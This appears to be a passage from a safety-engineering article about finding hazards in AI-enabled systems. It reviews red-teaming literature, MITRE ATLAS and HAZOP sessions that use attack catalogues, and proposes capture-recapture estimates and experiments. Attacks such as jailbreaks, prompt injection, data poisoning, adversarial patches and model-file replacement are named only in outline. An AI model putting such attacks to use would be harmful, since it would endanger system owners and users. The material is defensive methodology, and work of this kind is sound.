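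Walsh and colleagues designed the exercise partly in response to a complaint about how people test generative AI. In a 2025 review, Anusha Sinha and colleagues, also at the Software Engineering Institute, compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on red teaming in ordinary computer security. They found that AI red teams concentrated on the model instead of the system, and often didn't connect their attacks to real harm.

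*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the red team exploited an AI component in all 99 AI papers. None of these papers reported agreeing the terms of the test with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The security papers covered more of these stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

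These figures describe published papers, and red teams may do different things in practice. A researcher who has found a new way to jailbreak a model has little reason to include a network scan in the paper. The review also comes from the same institute as the wargame, so the two aren't independent.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a similar complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models. They want one level of testing for the model and another for the whole system throughout its development. Microsoft's testers seem to take a broader view, though. The first lesson in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) is to understand what the system can do and where people will use it.

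Sinha and colleagues reason that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it contains AI. They cite criticism of jailbreak research for ignoring easier routes, such as finding the same forbidden content with a web search. In the wargame, an intruder who can distract the drone with a decoy doesn't need to design a patch. Microsoft's second lesson is similarly that attackers can break an AI system without computing gradients, which show how to change an input to make a model err.

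Sinha and colleagues also point out that individually secure components can be vulnerable in combination, and that designers can build a secure system from insecure components by adding the right controls. The second point matters for machine learning because many of its vulnerabilities have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool classifiers, but have made little progress in making classifiers robust to them. David C's advice to put fixed safeguards outside the model to counter prompt injection therefore applies to these images too.

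### Analysing the design before the attacks

McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which researches machine learning security, made a related argument six years before the wargame. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) compares the excitement over new attacks on machine learning to the early days of software security, when engineers fixed one publicised bug after another and paid little attention to why their software had so many. McGraw and colleagues wanted to move beyond the "attack of the day" and examine designs for weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

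They divided a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data through training and evaluation to the model's outputs, and identified 78 risks. Some require an attacker and others are ordinary design flaws. Their top ten includes both data poisoning and overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and performs poorly on new data. They ranked adversarial examples first but warned that the focus on these attacks may be drawing attention away from other important risks.

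The nine components would work well as HAZOP nodes. One risk for raw data is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs later return to it as inputs. The insulin adviser has such a loop in its monthly retraining, so a team considering this risk could find the scenario in which a patient confirms doses out of habit.

However, the Institute's alternative to a list of attacks is also a long list, which McGraw and colleagues admit is "somewhat dauntingly large", and it could narrow a team's attention in the same way. The generic system also begins with data and ends with outputs, so it has no battery, radio link or operator. A Blue team that used the list would have thought about the training data but might still have missed the thin wires. McGraw and colleagues intended the list as a baseline and say that each design deserves its own analysis. They report no test of whether engineers find more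 with it.

### Attacks on the surrounding systems

A defender of catalogues could reply that the best ones already cover more than the model, and ATLAS partly supports this. The tactics MITRE took from its older catalogue, ATT&CK, describe how an intruder reaches the model, for example by stealing a password and then moving through the company's network. ATLAS's techniques include "Valid Accounts" and "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", neither of which requires the model to make a mistake. The entry for the chaff technique even covers the people who review the model's output.

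MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) also partly covers the physical world. Its description of the tactic AI Model Access includes access to the physical environment where a model's data is collected. This covers an intruder who walks past the drone's camera wearing a patch, and arguably one who wears a disguise.

The complaint that testers look only at the model is therefore unfair to ATLAS, though it may be fair to people who read only its entries about models. But in these examples, the systems surrounding a model are mostly computers, accounts and staff, and the physical environment matters as a source of the model's data. An attacker can exploit the aircraft's wires, battery and radio link without reaching either model. For those attacks, a flight engineer who knows what the drone does when it loses its signal would probably help more than a longer list of machine learning techniques.

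## How should a session use a catalogue, and how could its effect be measured?

People who know a system may find dangers that a machine learning catalogue leaves out, so they should speak before anyone reads the catalogue aloud. Two practice documents recommend this order for checklists in general. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), which reproduces the 2009 edition of the international standard IEC/ISO 31010 (a newer edition appeared in 2019), describes checklists as most useful after a more imaginative technique has identified new problems. ASEMS's *SWIFT*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, advises teams to brainstorm each category of question before opening the checklist, because relying on it as a "cheat sheet" may make them less creative. Neither document gives experimental evidence for the advice.

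The session below applies this order to a catalogue of attacks. Steps without a cited source are proposals, and nobody has tried the whole session.

### Before the session

The 2009 standard recommends a HAZOP team with design and operations expertise, including some people who had no direct part in the design. Bloomfield and colleagues add security experts. For the insulin adviser, a security specialist and an engineer from another product could join the six people suggested earlier, making a team of eight, the most that ASEMS recommends for SWIFT.

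The standard allows either general guidewords or ones customised to the system, so the team can add "taken as" and "reveals" to the usual list. It should do so before the session. If it adds a guideword after reading the catalogue, nobody can tell whether the guideword or the catalogue prompted a finding.

The catalogue also needs a keeper to select the relevant entries and match each one to its nodes. The security specialist is the obvious choice. The keeper explains each entry in a sentence and records which entries they left out and why, so that a reviewer can check the selection.

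ASEMS advises in one passage that only the leader should hold the checklist, but in another it tells the leader to circulate it to the whole team before the first session. Withholding it from the team is better here, because people who have read it can't do a pass uninfluenced by it. The leader shouldn't hold it either. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* makes the leader responsible for triggering the discussion, and a leader with the checklist at hand could easily steer people towards it without meaning to. Whoever keeps it instead could do the same, so they should speak last at each node during the guideword pass.

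### Two passes and a further round

In the guideword pass, the team applies the guidewords to each node and records accidental and malicious causes without using the catalogue. STPA analysts would instead examine each part of the control loop for causes of each unsafe control action. ASEMS recommends recording as many questions as possible before answering any, because people forget ideas when interrupted. A HAZOP team could similarly list all the causes of a deviation before discussing safeguards.

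In the catalogue pass, the keeper reads out an entry and the team tries it at every relevant node, because the same attack can differ between nodes. Poisoning at node 8 of the insulin adviser means fake users upload false histories, and better checks on new accounts might stop them. At node 9, it means someone replaces the new dose model on its way into service. Account checks wouldn't prevent that, but a digital signature on the file might. For each node, the team records a new row, a new cause for an existing row, a match with something it had already found, or a reason why the attack can't happen there.

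The keeper then puts the catalogue away, and the leader asks for causes that neither the guidewords nor the catalogue suggested. The ASEMS procedure ends with a similar request for "anything else". The experiments on generating further causes suggest asking each person for only one or two causes rather than ten. Questions about people and places may work better than questions about attacks. For example, asking "Who else is at home with the patient?" could lead someone to mention a child who plays with the phone.

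The recorder notes the pass that produced each finding.

| Node | Cause | Pass | Catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Confirmation | A relative who knows the passcode confirms a dose | Guideword | None |
| 1. Glucose readings | Someone alters the readings | Guideword, then matched in the catalogue pass | Evasion |
| 9. New dose model | Someone replaces the model file | Catalogue | Poisoning |
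| 6. Confirmation | A child playing with the phone confirms a dose | Further round | None |

These labels show when the team found a cause, but they don't prove that the catalogue was responsible. The team might have thought of the replaced file anyway if it had spent another hour on guidewords.

The team should stop once it has tried every entry at every relevant node and a further round over all the nodes has produced nothing that needs a new safeguard, rather than when it reaches the end of the catalogue. A round can also produce nothing new because people are tired, so the last one should take place at the start of a day. The team can also rank its findings then, when the catalogue's attacks are less fresh in everyone's mind. The UK Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to justify that the chosen techniques were sufficient to identify the full range of credible hazards. A record of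 the rounds would help with that, though it couldn't prove that the team had found every hazard.

### When to start with the list

A team of novices may have little to say in a guideword pass about attacks. The 2009 standard lists participants' lack of skill and knowledge as a weakness of brainstorming, and use by non-experts as a strength of checklists. It also warns that checklists inhibit imagination and cover only what people already know. These limits may be acceptable for people who have never heard of model inversion. The UK Ministry of Defence provides hazard checklists as inputs to preliminary hazard identification.

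Lack of time is another reason. At three minutes per deviation, a two-hour session would cover only 40 of the 168 deviations in the earlier estimate for the insulin adviser. Fifteen catalogue entries, each tried at two nodes, would take an hour and a half. A team with only one afternoon might sensibly make sure it covers the known attacks. It could also replace HAZOP with SWIFT, which is quicker because the team asks "what if?" questions about larger parts of the system.

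The case for starting with the list is strongest when nobody on the team knows about security, because then nobody can say whether an attack is feasible. As a partial remedy, ASEMS suggests that if an expert can't attend, the leader can collect the expert's questions beforehand and put them in the checklist. An absent security specialist could likewise choose the catalogue entries beforehand and explain how each might affect the product.

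Even these teams could spend ten minutes writing down their own worries first. This preserves ideas such as the relative with the passcode.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second sample. If half of the marked animals are in the second sample, that sample probably contains about half of the population. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software inspections to 1992. In an inspection, each inspector's list of faults is treated as a catch, and a fault that two inspectors report is a recapture.

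Suppose one team does a guideword pass on the insulin adviser and finds 24 scenarios. A second team, which never talks to the first, does a catalogue pass and finds 18, of which 12 are also on the first team's list. Together they have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so if it also found half of all the scenarios there are, the total is 36. A version of the calculation that works better for small numbers is

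N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

where n1 and n2 are the numbers that each team found, m is the number in common and N is the estimated total. Here N = (25 × 19)/13 − 1 = 35.5, so the teams have probably missed five or six scenarios.

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer confidence intervals to single figures because intervals are more informative. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 28 to 43 for this example. Since the teams have already found 30, they may have missed anywhere from none to 13. This range is valid only if the method's assumptions hold.

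One assumption is that every scenario is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Scenarios that neither team could have found don't affect the counts.

### How accurate the estimates have been

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues compared estimates of the number of defects in a document with the known number. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, working alone, had inspected eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers grouped the inspectors in every possible combination and applied several estimators to each group's findings.

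With two inspectors, three of the estimators had median errors of −36%, −45% and −52%. The estimator with the −45% error makes essentially the same assumptions as the formula above. If the estimate of 35.5 for the insulin adviser were too low by that much, the true total would be about 65, and the teams would have missed about 35 scenarios instead of five or six. Another estimator was closer on average, but some of its estimates were far too high.

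Briand and colleagues conclude that the method needs at least four inspectors. They tried scaling up the low estimates, but with two inspectors the results became too scattered to be useful. In an earlier paper on the same inspections, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (1997), Briand, El Emam and colleagues report that the best type of model had a median error of 5% to 16% with four or more inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet.

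Four complete HAZOP teams would be too expensive for most companies. A cheaper option is to have four or more team members privately list causes for a few nodes before the guideword pass, and compare their lists. However, a nurse and a sensor engineer look for different things, and Briand and colleagues point out that specialists find fewer defects in common. The smaller overlap would raise the estimate, possibly too far.

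The method has also been tried on hazards. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared the hazard logs of two contractors competing to supply the same military equipment. Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. An independent safety auditor matched hazards between the two logs halfway through the assessment phase, and a different auditor did so at the end, without seeing the first results.

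| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 46 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 40 | 41 |
| In common | 22 | 35 |
| Found in all | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 47 |

Caseley and colleagues used the simpler formula, n1 × n2 ÷ m. Part of the fall in the estimated total came from optional features that the customer dropped. Without those features, the halfway estimate was 67.5, which still leaves a large difference. Caseley and colleagues suggest the analysis had matured, but the auditors may also have matched hazards differently, which the estimate is sensitive to. One contractor had a single hazard called "human error" where the other had three, including inadequate training. An auditor who accepts more matches makes the analysis look more complete. Nobody knows how many hazards the equipment had, so the trial can't show whether 47 was right.

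The comparison was useful even without the estimate. One contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation. The Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. Comparing the logs was quick for most hazards.

AI companies could get similar counts from a trial of STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that companies without a structured method assign one or two people to analyse a single threat with STPA, then compare the results with hazards found with current techniques.

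### Why one team can't supply both counts

The formula requires the second search to be independent of the first. If the same team does both passes, it will remember its earlier findings and recognise scenarios during the catalogue pass that it would not have found from the catalogue alone. This increases the overlap between the two passes, which lowers the estimate of what is missing.

Suppose the team in the example also lists three more of its earlier findings in the catalogue pass because it remembers them. That pass then has 21 findings, 15 of which match earlier ones, and the estimated total falls to (25 × 22)/16 − 1 = 33.4. The team has still found 30 scenarios, so about three seem to be missing. If it recognises all 24 of its earlier findings, the estimate is exactly 30, and the team appears to have missed nothing.

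The opposite error occurs if the team records only new causes in the catalogue pass. The six new findings then have no overlap with the first 24, and the formula gives an estimated total of 174. A team that works alone should therefore report what each pass added and not estimate the total.

If an estimate from two separate teams suggests that many scenarios are missing, the teams have a reason to keep looking. They shouldn't stop just because the estimate is low, since the method often underestimates how many are missing.

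### The missing experiment

To test whether a catalogue helps, researchers would need to assign teams at random to three groups and give every team the same system and the same amount of time.

| Group | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| No catalogue | Guidewords | More time with guidewords |
| Catalogue first | Catalogue | Guidewords |
| Catalogue afterwards | Guidewords | Catalogue |

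Without the extra guideword time in the first group, a catalogue might seem to help only because its users worked for longer. The two catalogue groups have the same materials and time, so a difference between them would come from the order.

The researchers would also need a reference set of scenarios that could happen to the system. Safety engineers, security specialists and users could write these independently, and the researchers could plant some flaws in the design. Before the sessions, judges would label each scenario as listed or unlisted, according to whether the catalogue had an entry for it. Teams will probably find valid scenarios that are missing from the set. The judges should assess each new scenario without knowing which group it came from, add the valid ones to the set and rescore every team. They should also count the invalid scenarios, so that a team can't improve its score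 by guessing.

Listed and unlisted scenarios need separate scores because a combined total can hide the catalogue's effect. If a team finds five more listed scenarios with the catalogue but misses five unlisted ones it would otherwise have found, its total stays the same. If lists narrow attention, teams that see the catalogue first should find fewer unlisted scenarios than teams that see it afterwards. If both groups find the same number of unlisted scenarios, the order probably matters little.

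The number of teams needed depends on the size of the effect. A large effect is conventionally 0.8 standard deviations. If teams found ten unlisted scenarios on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, a large effect would be a difference of two scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.8² = 24.5 teams, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for that significance level and chance of detection. The number rises to 26 because the researchers must estimate the standard deviation from their own data.

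Three groups would require 78 teams, or 312 people in teams of four. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 standard deviations would require 64 teams per group. The control tower experiment, with five professionals per group, could reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more.

Few companies could spare hundreds of safety engineers. Researchers could recruit students or people on HAZOP training courses, but results from beginners might not apply to experienced teams, who may use a catalogue differently.

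### Testing with an old edition

An easier test would use later additions to the catalogue as its reference set. MITRE ATLAS grew by 35 techniques between September 2025 and May 2026. Researchers could give some teams the September release and others no list, then count how many of each team's scenarios match techniques added later. If the teams with the old release find fewer matches, that would suggest the list narrowed their search.

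Someone would first have to remove additions that only rename or divide an older technique or that don't apply to the system. This approach saves the work of writing a reference set, but a reliable comparison would still need many teams.

People taking part now may also have read about attacks that MITRE added in May. To avoid this, researchers could give teams the current release, store their worksheets for a year and then score them against the entries MITRE has added since. The teams couldn't have read those entries before the session, though they may have known the research behind them.

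Either version would measure only part of what a list can lead people to miss, because later editions will still leave out causes such as the relative with the passcode.
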